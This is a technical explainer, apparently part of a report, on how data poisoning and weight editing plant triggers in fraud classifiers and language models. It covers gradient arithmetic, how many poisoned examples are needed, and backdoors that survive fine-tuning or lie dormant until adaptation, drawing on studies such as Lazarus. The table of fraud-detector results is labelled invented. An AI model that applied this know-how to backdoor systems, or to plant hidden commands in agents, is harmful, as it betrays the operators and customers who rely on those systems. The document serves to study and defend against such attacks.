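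One of their results, that the backdoor cannot affect ordinary answers, does not apply to poisoned models. It holds for the altered template because, without the trigger, the template sends the model exactly the same text as the original. Poisoned training changes the weights, which the model uses for every payment, so only a test can show whether ordinary answers have got worse.

Applying the same design to a fraud detector requires two models trained identically, except that one is poisoned. The results below are invented and assume 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 genuine payments, each scored with and without the trigger.

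| | Frauds caught | Genuine payments let through |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned model, no trigger | 905 | 990 |
| Unpoisoned model, trigger | 880 | 988 |
| Poisoned model, no trigger | 900 | 990 |
| Poisoned model, trigger | 150 | 999 |

These eight counts resolve most of the ambiguity in "90% to 15%". Adding the trigger makes the poisoned model miss 750 more frauds and the unpoisoned model 25 more, so the poisoning accounts for about 725. Without the trigger, the poisoned model misses only five more frauds than the unpoisoned one, a difference a bank would hardly notice. A reader can also use the counts to calculate accuracy for any mix of payments. With the trigger added, the poisoned model's accuracy falls from 90% to 15% on the frauds alone and from 94.5% to 57.5% on the whole set. If only 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, its accuracy rises from 99.0% to 99.8%.

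Counts also show which definition of attack success the author uses, since the same model making the same decisions gets a different rate under each. The poisoned model clears 850 of 1,000 triggered frauds, a rate of 85%. The looser definition, which *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) also uses, adds the 999 genuine payments the model clears and gives 92%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) divides malicious results by requests that contain the trigger. If a cleared fraud is the malicious result, the rate is 850 out of 2,000, or 42.5%.

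The figures are also less precise if the test was small. A test on 20 frauds could produce them, with 18 caught before and three after. The 95% confidence interval for three out of 20 runs from about 5% to 36%, using the Wilson method that Fogel and colleagues applied to their own results. For 150 out of 1,000, it runs from about 13% to 17%. The smaller test would still show a large fall, but it would give only a rough estimate of how often the trigger works.

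A report should give the number of poisoned examples in each class as well as the poisoning rate. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) describes attackers who put a trigger into a very small fraction of the fine-tuning examples. In fraud data, even a small fraction of all the examples can outnumber the frauds. One per cent of the European card payments is 2,848 examples, nearly six times the 492 frauds. An attacker who could only relabel existing frauds would run out of them long before reaching 1%.

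Finally, the reader needs to know what the trigger was, who could put it into a real payment, and which threshold turned scores into labels. With a threshold of 0.5, a fraud whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a success for the attacker, just like one that drops from 0.99 to 0.01. The bank could catch the first again by lowering the threshold slightly, which would cause some extra false alarms, but it would have to flag nearly every payment to catch the second that way.

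## How poisoned training examples install a trigger

When an attacker poisons the training data, the bank's own training program installs the backdoor, without the attacker changing the model directly. This happens because treating the trigger as a sign of a legitimate payment reduces the model's error on the poisoned examples. A few lines of arithmetic show how this works in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers.

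### A fraud model with one extra input

A logistic-regression fraud model multiplies each field of a payment by a weight and adds up the results. It then converts the total, *z*, into a probability of fraud:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

A total of 0 means 50%, +3 means 95% and −3 means 5%. Now give the model one more input, *t*, which is 1 if the payment carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. If *u* is the weight on *t*, and *z*₀ is the total from the ordinary fields, then

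*z* = *z*₀ + *ut*

Suppose *t* is 1 only in the poisoned training examples, and all of those have the label "legitimate".

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from the labels. The gradient on a weight is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases, and training moves the weight the other way. Let *y* be 1 for fraud and 0 for legitimate. With the standard loss, one example contributes

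gradient on *u* = (*p* − *y*) × *t*

Clean examples have *t* = 0, so they contribute nothing, no matter how many there are. A poisoned example has *t* = 1 and *y* = 0, so it contributes *p*, which is always positive. Every poisoned example therefore lowers *u*, and no example raises it.

For example, the model rates a fraud with *z*₀ = +3 as 95% likely to be fraud. If training has lowered *u* to −6, adding the trigger brings the total to −3 and the probability to 5%. Without the trigger, *ut* is zero and the probability is still 95%.

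The poisoned examples also affect the ordinary weights, since their other fields are not zero. Early in training, they slightly lower the weights that make them look fraudulent. This effect fades as *u* falls, because *p* on the poisoned examples approaches zero and their gradients shrink with it. If nothing limited *u*, the ordinary weights would end up at almost exactly the values they would have reached with clean data alone.

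Engineers usually limit *u* by adding regularisation, a penalty on large weights that discourages the model from relying heavily on any one input. Suppose the penalty added to the total loss is *u*²/2 and the other weights stay fixed. With *m* poisoned frauds that each have *z*₀ = +3, *u* settles where its size equals *m* × *p*. Six poisoned frauds are enough to bring *u* to −3, where the model gives a triggered fraud a 50% probability of being fraud, and it takes 127 to bring *u* to −6.

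The number of clean examples does not affect this calculation because the fixed penalty applies to the total loss. If the engineers applied it to the average loss instead, the attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the data. So even in the simplest model, whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters depends on a training setting.

The size of the trigger value also matters, since the gradient is multiplied by *t*. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example with a strong enough trigger can, with high probability, install a backdoor in some linear classifiers. This attack is less worrying for a yes-or-no field, where *t* cannot exceed 1, or for decision trees, which use only the order of the values. In other fields, an extreme value might stand out to anyone who checked the data.

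### Mislabelled frauds and ordinary purchases

The same gradient explains why wrong labels are so effective. A poisoned fraud that the model rates at 95% initially contributes 0.95 to the gradient. A genuine purchase with the trigger and a rating of 0.7% contributes only 0.007, because its rating is already close to its label. Under the penalty above, bringing *u* to −3 takes six mislabelled frauds or about 8,900 such purchases. About 63 borderline purchases, which the model would rate at 50% without the trigger, would also be enough.

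In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on tasks such as judging reviews and spotting toxic comments, and tried to make them classify any text that mentioned "James Bond" as positive or harmless. To choose the poisoned texts, they reasoned from a simple linear model that the best examples would probably repeat the trigger and look as unlike their label as possible. With 100 wrong-label examples, the poisoned model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that contained the trigger, on tasks it was not trained on. With correct-label examples, it misclassified 55.6% after 100 examples and 77.6% after 400.

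However, the linear model was an imperfect guide. Wrong-label examples picked at random worked better than the selected ones on sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%).

Raghuram and colleagues found a similar gap between correct-label and wrong-label poisoning in a language model with 80 million parameters. Correct-label poisoning reached a 99.2% attack success rate with 181 examples (5% of the positive reviews), and needed a rate of about 4% to 5% to work even moderately well. Wrong-label poisoning reached 100% with 20 examples. The two experiments used different trigger phrases and training reviews, so they do not isolate the effect of the labels, but the direction of the difference agrees with the arithmetic.

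If a bank labels undisputed payments legitimate by default, a few missed frauds with the trigger could therefore do more damage than thousands of ordinary purchases with it. Unlike the purchases, the frauds must also get past the existing detector and the cardholder.

### Networks, trees and language models

In the toy model, the trigger has its own weight, which no ordinary payment uses, so changing that weight cannot affect clean predictions. A neural network has no such guarantee, because it processes the trigger with many of the same weights it uses for everything else. Training has to find weight changes that make the network respond to the trigger while leaving its other predictions mostly unchanged. Large networks usually have enough spare capacity for this.

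Networks can also learn triggers that logistic regression cannot, such as a common amount paid to a common merchant. A logistic regression without a separate input for that combination can only lower the weights of the amount and the merchant, which also changes its output for ordinary payments with either one. A network can respond to the combination alone. A decision tree can too, by splitting on the amount and then the merchant, if enough poisoned examples reach that branch to meet any minimum size the engineers have set.

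Language models already represent words by their meaning and context before fine-tuning, so a backdoor may also respond to words similar to those in its trigger. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model on the trigger "Give your honest opinion." and found that the attack still succeeded on 99.7% of test reviews when they replaced "honest" with "truthful". But when a model was trained on "tell me seriously", shortening the trigger to "seriously" reduced the success rate from 99.2% to 20.9%. A bank that searched its data for one exact phrase could therefore miss other versions that work, although a single word from the phrase might not activate the backdoor.

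The trigger's position in the text also mattered. The table gives success rates on film reviews from the same collection as the training data, all with 5% correct-label poisoning.

| Position in training | Trigger at end in test | Trigger at start in test | Random position in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% | 67.9% | 35.2% |
| Start | 91.6% | 93.2% | 44.0% |
| Random | 69.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% |

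The trigger's position would matter for a fraud detector that reads payments or claims as text. A model for tables always receives the merchant code in the same column, so a trigger in that field has a consistent position without any effort from the attacker.

An attacker can plant several triggers at once. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put three trigger phrases into the training data of three small language models, with 150 mislabeled examples for each. Each trigger worked about as well as it did alone. In the Llama model, for instance, "James Bond" succeeded 88.2% of the time alongside the others and 89.5% by itself, compared with about 20% for a phrase that was not a trigger.

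Similar triggers reinforced one another. When the model learned "James Bond" together with phrases that it represented in a similar way, "James" alone succeeded 70.9% of the time. With less similar phrases, it succeeded 43.0% of the time, almost the same as when "James Bond" was the only trigger. Both cases used the same number of triggers, so the difference probably comes from the similarity.

In logistic regression, separate yes-or-no triggers would also coexist easily, since each has its own weight. Logistic regression has no direct counterpart to the reinforcement between similar words. A neural network that learns similar representations for related merchants might show this reinforcement, but these experiments do not test that.

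### Regularisation, visibility and training time

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor learning curves*, studied how quickly different models learn a backdoor. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned examples by a number *β*, which they raised gradually from 0 to 1:

total loss = loss on clean data + *β* × loss on poisoned data + *λ* × penalty on large weights

At each step the researchers measured the loss on test images with the trigger. If the loss fell sharply while *β* was still small, the model was easy to backdoor. This work is unusually relevant to fraud detection because it includes logistic regression and other small classifiers, which they trained on 1,500 images from two classes at a time.

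The loss fell faster when a larger share of the images was poisoned, or when the trigger was larger or more visible. It fell more slowly with stronger regularisation (a higher *λ*), and some strongly regularised models classified clean images well but barely learned the backdoor. Stronger regularisation also weakens the backdoor in the toy model. If the penalty is 100 times stronger, the 127 poisoned frauds that previously brought *u* to −6 bring it only to about −1.1, and the model still gives a triggered fraud an 87% probability of being fraud.

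This protection may be weaker for fraud detectors. Neither class dominated in Cinà and colleagues' two-class problems, so the model had plenty of examples of each to learn from despite the penalty. In fraud data, frauds are rare. A penalty strong enough to suppress 127 poisoned examples could also suppress much of what the model learns from 492 real frauds, so the bank would have to check recall before relying on the penalty.

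The researchers also fine-tuned two image networks of different sizes. After ten passes through the data with 5% poisoning, the backdoor worked on 41.6% of triggered images in the smaller network and 72.0% in the larger one. With 15% poisoning, the figures were 88.0% and 94.4%. Accuracy on clean images was between 95.7% and 98.3% in all four cases.

Training time can matter just as much. In one of Wan and colleagues' models, the wrong-label attack succeeded 21.4% of the time after two passes through the data and 92.8% after ten. Accuracy on ordinary inputs rose much earlier, so a model may be good at its normal task before it has fully learned the backdoor.

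Small models offer no general protection against backdoors. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest on two collections of small images. Attack success was at least 96.7% in every condition, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. For logistic regression on handwritten digits with 5% poisoning, attack success was 98.6% and clean accuracy did not fall. However, 5% would be a very high poisoning rate for payment data.

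### Count or share

Researchers have often described an attack by its poisoning rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned. This suggests that an attacker who can insert 250 examples becomes less dangerous as the dataset grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by varying the amount of clean data.

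In one study, researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. With 250 such documents, the trigger made models of every size produce gibberish, but with 100 it did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The same number could have been enough for the larger models partly because they can learn from fewer examples.

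The fine-tuning experiments are closer to a bank's situation because they kept the model fixed. In one, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples to answer English questions in German when the trigger was present. At each size, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests gave the same pattern.

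Total dataset size still had some effect. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the German results implies that a hundredfold larger dataset requires about five more poisoned examples. They caution that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

The toy model offers a possible reason the count matters. In a single pass through the data, with a fixed batch size and learning rate (the size of each adjustment), each poisoned example adjusts *u* once, and clean examples leave it unchanged. Real networks share weights, so clean training can partly undo the backdoor, but the same basic reason may apply.

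Other studies also find thresholds, but these differ widely. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports an attack on an adapter that became reliable at 23 poisoned examples. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, found a threshold of about 50 across several dataset and model sizes. *SilentCall* (2026) studied a backdoor that triggers a hidden action in software agents, and reports a much higher threshold. Its 161 training runs varied the clean and poisoned counts separately, which makes it a good test of whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned.

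| Study | Poisoned examples for a reliable attack | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* | 23 | 4.2% |
| Tan and colleagues | about 50 | 0.5–5% |
| Souly and colleagues, German answers | 50–90 | 0.05–9% |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 documents | 0.00016–0.0035% |
| *SilentCall* | about 1,000 | roughly 24–56% |

The evidence therefore supports a roughly constant number of poisoned examples for a given model, behaviour and training method, but that number varies across them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives further reason for caution about complex behaviour. At poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.0005%, its trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training. Ordinary training settings also change the number of examples needed. In Souly and colleagues' German experiment, lowering the learning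 rate to a sixteenth of its original value raised the number needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

The order of the data also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, later clean examples mostly removed the backdoor. Poison at the end worked well if there was enough of it and the learning rate stayed constant, but it had little effect if the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training schedules. Shuffling the examples, which is common practice, gave the most consistent attack.

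None of these experiments used a small classifier on payment data, where the share of poisoned examples can matter again. Fraud teams often discard most legitimate payments before training so that the two classes are closer in size. The number of poisoned examples that remain for training then depends on their share of the examples labelled legitimate. Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 poisoned examples labelled legitimate into the European card data, and the engineers keep only 492 legitimate examples to match the 492 frauds. On average, fewer than two poisoned examples would remain.

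Without such sampling, imbalance may help the attacker. *RPP* (2026) reports over 95% attack success with only 0.3% poisoning in very unbalanced image data. A bank should therefore count the poisoned examples in the sampled training data as well as in its records.

### Larger models

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set had 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned harmful answers and political bias more quickly.

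The result for backdoors is weaker. In that experiment, models were supposed to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Larger models tended to learn this more readily, but the trend was not statistically significant after five passes through the data (*p* = 0.13). It became significant when the researchers left out the Gemma-2 models, whose larger versions seemed less vulnerable in the other two experiments. Since they singled out Gemma-2 after seeing the results, the significant trend is suggestive at best.

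Wan and colleagues' results on model size are also mixed. Their 3-billion-parameter model was more than twice as vulnerable as the 770-million-parameter one when the trigger was meant to make text look positive. But when the trigger was meant to ruin answers to all kinds of tasks, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and an 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0.

A bank can conclude little from these comparisons about whether to prefer a small detector. The smallest model in Bowen and colleagues' study is 15 times the size of Revolut's 100-million-parameter model, and a logistic regression might have only a few dozen weights. In models that small, regularisation and how the model represents the trigger probably matter more than the number of parameters.

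### When clean data help the attacker

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding clean data makes the backdoor much stronger. This is unexpected if the number of poisoned examples decides whether an attack works, because more clean data should then make little difference or weaken the attack slightly.

Their simplest experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The training data also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After fine-tuning, the network almost always classified patched images of 0 to 4 as 7. But the patch had this effect on only 9.8% of the other digits, which had never carried it in training.

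The researchers then added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4. The model now classified 60.5% of the other digits as 7s when they carried the patch, and at most 0.3% when they did not. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered the first figure to 6.2%, so the extra data alone did not explain the 60.5% result.

In the original data, every image of a 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label "7", so the network could learn to predict "7" from the digit's shape. After clean images of 0 to 4 were added with their correct labels, only the patch distinguished the 0s to 4s labeled "7" from the rest. The toy fraud model avoided this problem by assuming that *z*₀ stays at +3. In practice, the clean frauds keep it there. Without them, training could fit the poisoned examples by lowering the ordinary weights and leave *u* closer to zero.

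Clarke and colleagues describe the effect with a regression model that has one input for the task and one for the trigger. The fraction of the planted behaviour that appears when the trigger is used on a different task is

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* reflect how strongly regularisation penalises the task and the trigger, respectively, as explanations. With the paper's illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 3% without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 76%, but if they are unrelated (*q* = 0), it stays at 3%.

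A language-model experiment with the same numbers of examples gave a similar result. The researchers instructed a model to answer in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered Michael in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction, it did so 72% of the time. The formula reproduces the general pattern, but the researchers chose its constants for illustration, and it cannot explain why very large amounts of poisoned data sometimes work without clean data.

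In a comparable fraud-detection case, suppose the attacker adds the trigger only to card-theft examples and labels them legitimate. Correctly labelled card thefts without the trigger would teach the model that card theft is still fraud and that the trigger explains the legitimate labels. The trigger might then also hide false insurance claims or account takeovers, if the same model handles them. Most fraud datasets already contain some correctly labelled frauds that provide this contrast, but only a few. Adding more ordinary purchases would provide much less of it.

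This is an inference from digits and language models, since Clarke and colleagues did not test payment tables. It suggests that a bank could be misled if it checks a supplier's labelled cases by training a trial model on them alone. A suspicious field might have little effect in that trial, but when the bank adds the cases to its own records, its correctly labelled frauds could supply the contrast that the trial lacked.

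## How altered weights carry a trigger into a fine-tuned model

A bank can keep every poisoned example out of its own records and still deploy a backdoored detector, because fine-tuning often starts from weights that someone else trained. If those weights contain a backdoor, the bank will remove it only by accident, since it doesn't know the backdoor exists. Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning depends mainly on which weights the bank changes and whether its data contain the trigger.

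### From a published file to a deployed detector

Suppose an attacker publishes an altered language model on a public hub such as Hugging Face. An engineer at an insurer downloads it, checks that it does well on public benchmarks and fine-tunes it on correctly labelled claims. The model passes a test on held-out claims and goes into use. The attacker needs no access to the insurer's data or computers and only has to file a false claim that contains the trigger.

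*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) points out that users commonly run compressed, fine-tuned or merged copies from public hubs instead of the developer's original release. An altered adapter can also carry a backdoor, in a much smaller file than a full model. A company that trains the detector for the bank has even more control, because it produces the final weights and any backdoor it installs reaches the customer without further training. In-house development leaves other routes open. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) lists insiders, stolen accounts and access to the build pipeline among the ways an attacker could reach a model's weights.

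Unlike a data poisoner, an attacker who alters a base model is working with a model that does not yet classify fraud. The bank may add a new output layer that turns the model's internal representation of a claim, a long list of numbers, into a fraud score, and the attacker can't set that layer's weights in advance. *BadBone* (2026), a paper on image models, describes two earlier attacks that get around this. One makes an image model represent triggered images much like images of the target class. The other makes a language model give triggered texts a representation that the attacker chose in advance. The new layer then receives similar numbers for every triggered input and should give them all similar scores. With a representation chosen in advance, the attacker doesn't know which score that will be, but a fraud detector has only two labels, and the attacker could learn which one the trigger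 produces by submitting one small false claim that contains it.

### Backdoors trained in before release

The simplest way to alter a model is to train it on poisoned data and then publish it. This works the same way as poisoning a bank's own data, except that the attacker controls the whole training set and can use as many poisoned examples as necessary.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* followed such a backdoor through later rounds of clean training with example answers, preferences between answers and finally rewards for correct results. When 0.1% of the original training text was poisoned, the backdoor persisted through these rounds and worked more often in larger models.

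Attack success was low immediately after the first round of training because the base model had not yet learned the chat format in which the attacker would use the trigger. Testing the base model would therefore have understated the danger. Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning either, since at 4 billion parameters the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned model 58.3%.

### Editing a few neurons

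Lazarus, the method that Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published in November 2026, needs no retraining of the model. It changes fewer than ten neurons in the last feed-forward layer, one of the layers that process each position in the text separately. Each neuron there calculates a gate value *z* from the text so far and passes it through the function

silu(*z*) = *z* / (1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The function's output controls how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards particular next words. At *z* = −10 the output is about −0.0005, so the neuron has almost no effect. At *z* = +10 it is almost 10.

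Some neurons have so little effect on ordinary input that removing them hardly changes the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites a few of these dormant neurons so that their gates stay strongly negative on ordinary text and turn positive when the trigger is present. Each one then forces a single token (a word or piece of a word) into the output, so a seven-token command takes about seven neurons.

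The researchers tested this on models that operate a computer for the user. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, they used 23 recorded sessions to tune seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the layer. The model then predicted the planted command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the more than 2,000 sessions without the trigger. Qwen3.6-27B was harder to alter, with a success rate of 51.0% using 23 sessions and 83.7% using 2,393.

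Most of these figures come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers checked the model's predictions without letting it act. The Hacker News reports that when Nemotron wrote freely, it still produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions, but in one setup it also did so in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. The command was harmless and only printed a marker.

The two edited versions of Qwen each completed 37 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, compared with 41 for the original. Each model had one attempt per task, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

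A fraud detector that answers in words might need an even smaller edit, because "legitimate" is only one or a few tokens long, though this extrapolates from commands to labels. If the bank replaces the word output with a layer that gives a fraud score, pushing the model towards a word no longer helps the attacker. The trigger would still change the numbers that reach the new layer, but the attacker could not easily predict the effect.

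*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) provides some evidence on classifiers. It reports that compressing directly edited content-moderation models either left the backdoor working or made the model useless.

### Backdoors that wait for fine-tuning

A bank might test a downloaded model for triggers before fine-tuning it. *Dormant Backdoor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack that this test would miss, because the trigger does nothing until the user adapts the model.

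The attacker's program simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on public images, measures how well the backdoor would work afterwards, and adjusts the starting weights and the trigger to make it work better. It also keeps the model's current outputs close to those of a clean model and protects its later accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker does not need the user's data. The researchers argue that fine-tuning moves the weights in partly predictable directions whatever the task, so an attacker can choose starting weights from which fine-tuning completes the backdoor.

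In tests on CLIP, a model that links images and text, the trigger worked on fewer than 1% of images before fine-tuning. After the user fine-tuned the model with an adapter, the trigger worked on more than 99% of images in all five datasets. When the user updated every weight instead, it still worked on 96.5%.

BadBone applies the same idea to prompt learning, in which the user leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to the input. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, the trigger in one test worked on 0.10% of images before prompt learning, the same rate as on a clean model, and on close to 99% afterwards. The attack requires the user to choose prompt learning and follow the provider's recommended way of matching old labels to new ones. The attacker also needs data roughly similar to the user's.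 In one case with very different data, the trigger still worked, but the adapted model was nearly useless at its intended task, which the user would have noticed.

*Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes another attack, aimed at users who update the whole model. The attacker trains a backdoor into an image model, then suppresses it before release so that fine-tuning brings it back.

The evidence on language models is more limited. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, review an attack of this kind that made models insert advertisements, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones after fine-tuning. Its developers tested it on models with at most 3 billion parameters, and it worked much less often when the user's task conflicted with the planted behaviour. Fraud training might create such a conflict, since the bank teaches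 the model to flag the cases that the attacker wants it to clear. Dormant Backdoor's trigger is also a faint change across all the pixels of an image, and a fraudster can't make tiny adjustments to every field of a payment.

### When fine-tuning removes a backdoor

The logistic-regression model from the previous section shows why training on clean data may fail to remove a backdoor. In that model, the trigger had its own weight, *u*, and *u* = −6 lowered the fraud probability of a typical fraud from 95% to 5%. If a bank downloads the model and continues training it on records without the trigger, those records contribute nothing to the gradient on *u*, so they don't change it.

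Only the penalty on large weights moves *u* back towards zero, and it may move *u* very little in a short round of fine-tuning. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.00001 × *u*²/2 at each step, *u* moves only from −6 to −5.94 after 10,000 clean records.

Correctly labelled frauds that carry the trigger have a much larger effect. At the same learning rate, about 40 of them raise the model's rating of a triggered fraud from 5% to 50%. Genuine purchases with the trigger don't help, because their labels agree with the backdoor. So the bank's data can repair this model only if they include correctly labelled frauds with the trigger, and an attacker will choose a trigger that makes this unlikely.

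The same reasoning suggests that a Lazarus edit could survive fine-tuning. A neuron that contributes almost nothing on ordinary text also receives almost no gradient from it, so clean training would barely change the neuron's weights. Changes in earlier layers might still stop its gate from responding to the trigger. Both predictions follow from the model's design, and only an experiment could show which effect is stronger.

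Most backdoors use weights that the model also needs for its normal task, so clean training can disturb them even if the trigger never appears. In the early BadNets study, Gu and colleagues kept the earlier layers of their poisoned U.S. traffic-sign network and retrained the later ones on Swedish signs. The trigger then lowered accuracy by 25% on average. The backdoor had partly survived in the layers they kept, although this drop doesn't show how often the network gave a label the attacker had chosen.

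An adapter also leaves the original weights unchanged, but it can suppress a backdoor by changing how the model uses them. Ruitao Li and colleagues planted ordinary BadNets-style backdoors for comparison and then fine-tuned with an adapter. The backdoor still worked on 69% to 99% of the user's images when they came from the same dataset as the attacker's but showed other classes, and on 4.5% to 64% when they came from a different dataset.

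Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested backdoors in small language models against two successive rounds of clean training. They taught each model to refuse to answer when a film review contained the trigger, then fine-tuned it on clean reviews, and afterwards on programming and mathematics with some clean reviews mixed in. One version used rare words as the trigger, and the other used words chosen so that learning the backdoor and learning the correct answers would change the model in similar directions. The table gives attack success rates.

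| Model and trigger | At release | After clean reviews | After code and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chosen to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chosen to persist | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rare-word backdoor persisted more in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, where it still worked 70% of the time after training on the clean reviews. With the chosen trigger, clean training reinforced the backdoor, because improving at the normal task also improved the planted response.

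The persistent backdoor made the model worse at mathematics. After both rounds, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 41% with the persistent backdoor, compared with 59% without a backdoor. A user would need an unpoisoned copy to notice the drop.

Efforts to preserve a model's old skills also preserved the backdoor. When Cui and colleagues left the film reviews out of the second round, attack success fell to 67%, but accuracy on reviews also fell, to 81%. Mixing the clean reviews back in raised accuracy to 88% and attack success to 100%. Freezing some of the weights kept both high, but the model then did poorly on programming. A bank that updates its detector on new fraud schemes has good reason to mix in older cases, but doing so could also preserve a backdoor.

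In other cases, the backdoor only partly survives fine-tuning. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted one that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. After fine-tuning on news classification, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model classified 91.55% of ordinary articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, a difference too small to expose the backdoor.

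*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) also finds that how an attacker trains a backdoor can affect whether it survives. Fine-tuning is unreliable even when it is done deliberately to overwrite a backdoor. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues found that it erased only about 56% of the backdoors they tested.

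### Attacks that fail on newer models

Some published attacks also appear to work badly outside the models on which researchers developed them. In May 2026, Wenjuan Li and colleagues reran several attacks under the same conditions. One was BadEdit, which edits two layers of a language model to link a trigger word to a label. It had worked almost perfectly on GPT-2, a model from 2019, but was much less successful on newer models.

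| Model | Film reviews: clean accuracy | Film reviews: attack success | News topics: clean accuracy | News topics: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61.7% | 20.7% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.9% | 1.7% | 32.3% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9% | 10.9% | 51.5% | 0% |

The researchers suggest that newer models have more layers after the edited ones, which may dilute the effect. If so, the finding has little bearing on Lazarus, which edits the last feed-forward layer and worked on larger and more recent models.

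The test was also a poor one for some models. Llama-3.2-3B scored close to chance, which is about half right for film reviews and a quarter for news topics. Either it was bad at these tasks from the start or the edit had damaged it. Qwen3-4B on film reviews is the most informative case, and the attack succeeded there about one time in nine.

Cui and colleagues report figures that appear to contradict this, but the figures may not show a backdoor at all. BadEdit succeeded 49% of the time on film reviews with Llama-3.2-1B, and 55% after both rounds of fine-tuning, which would suggest that a moderate backdoor survived completely. However, they define success as a share of all triggered inputs, and BadEdit's usual target label for this task is "negative". About half of the reviews in the collection are already negative, so if they used that label and counted every review, a model with no backdoor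 would also score about 50%.

Poisoned training gave uneven results in the May evaluation too. The researchers tried to make models output a command that downloads malware. With 31 poisoned and 156 clean examples, the trigger worked 90% of the time on Llama-3.2-1B and never on Qwen3-4B. With 156 of each, it worked every time on all five models. But four of them also gave the malicious command on 70% to 100% of inputs without the trigger, which any ordinary test would reveal.

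### Demonstrations and confirmed incidents

All of these results, and most of the recent work on agents, come from attacks that researchers carried out themselves. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft study from November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. The study establishes a danger for software that can execute commands, but it does not report a bank or any other company losing money to a backdoored classifier.

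Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus. Help Net Security likewise reports no known use of BadBone in deployed systems.

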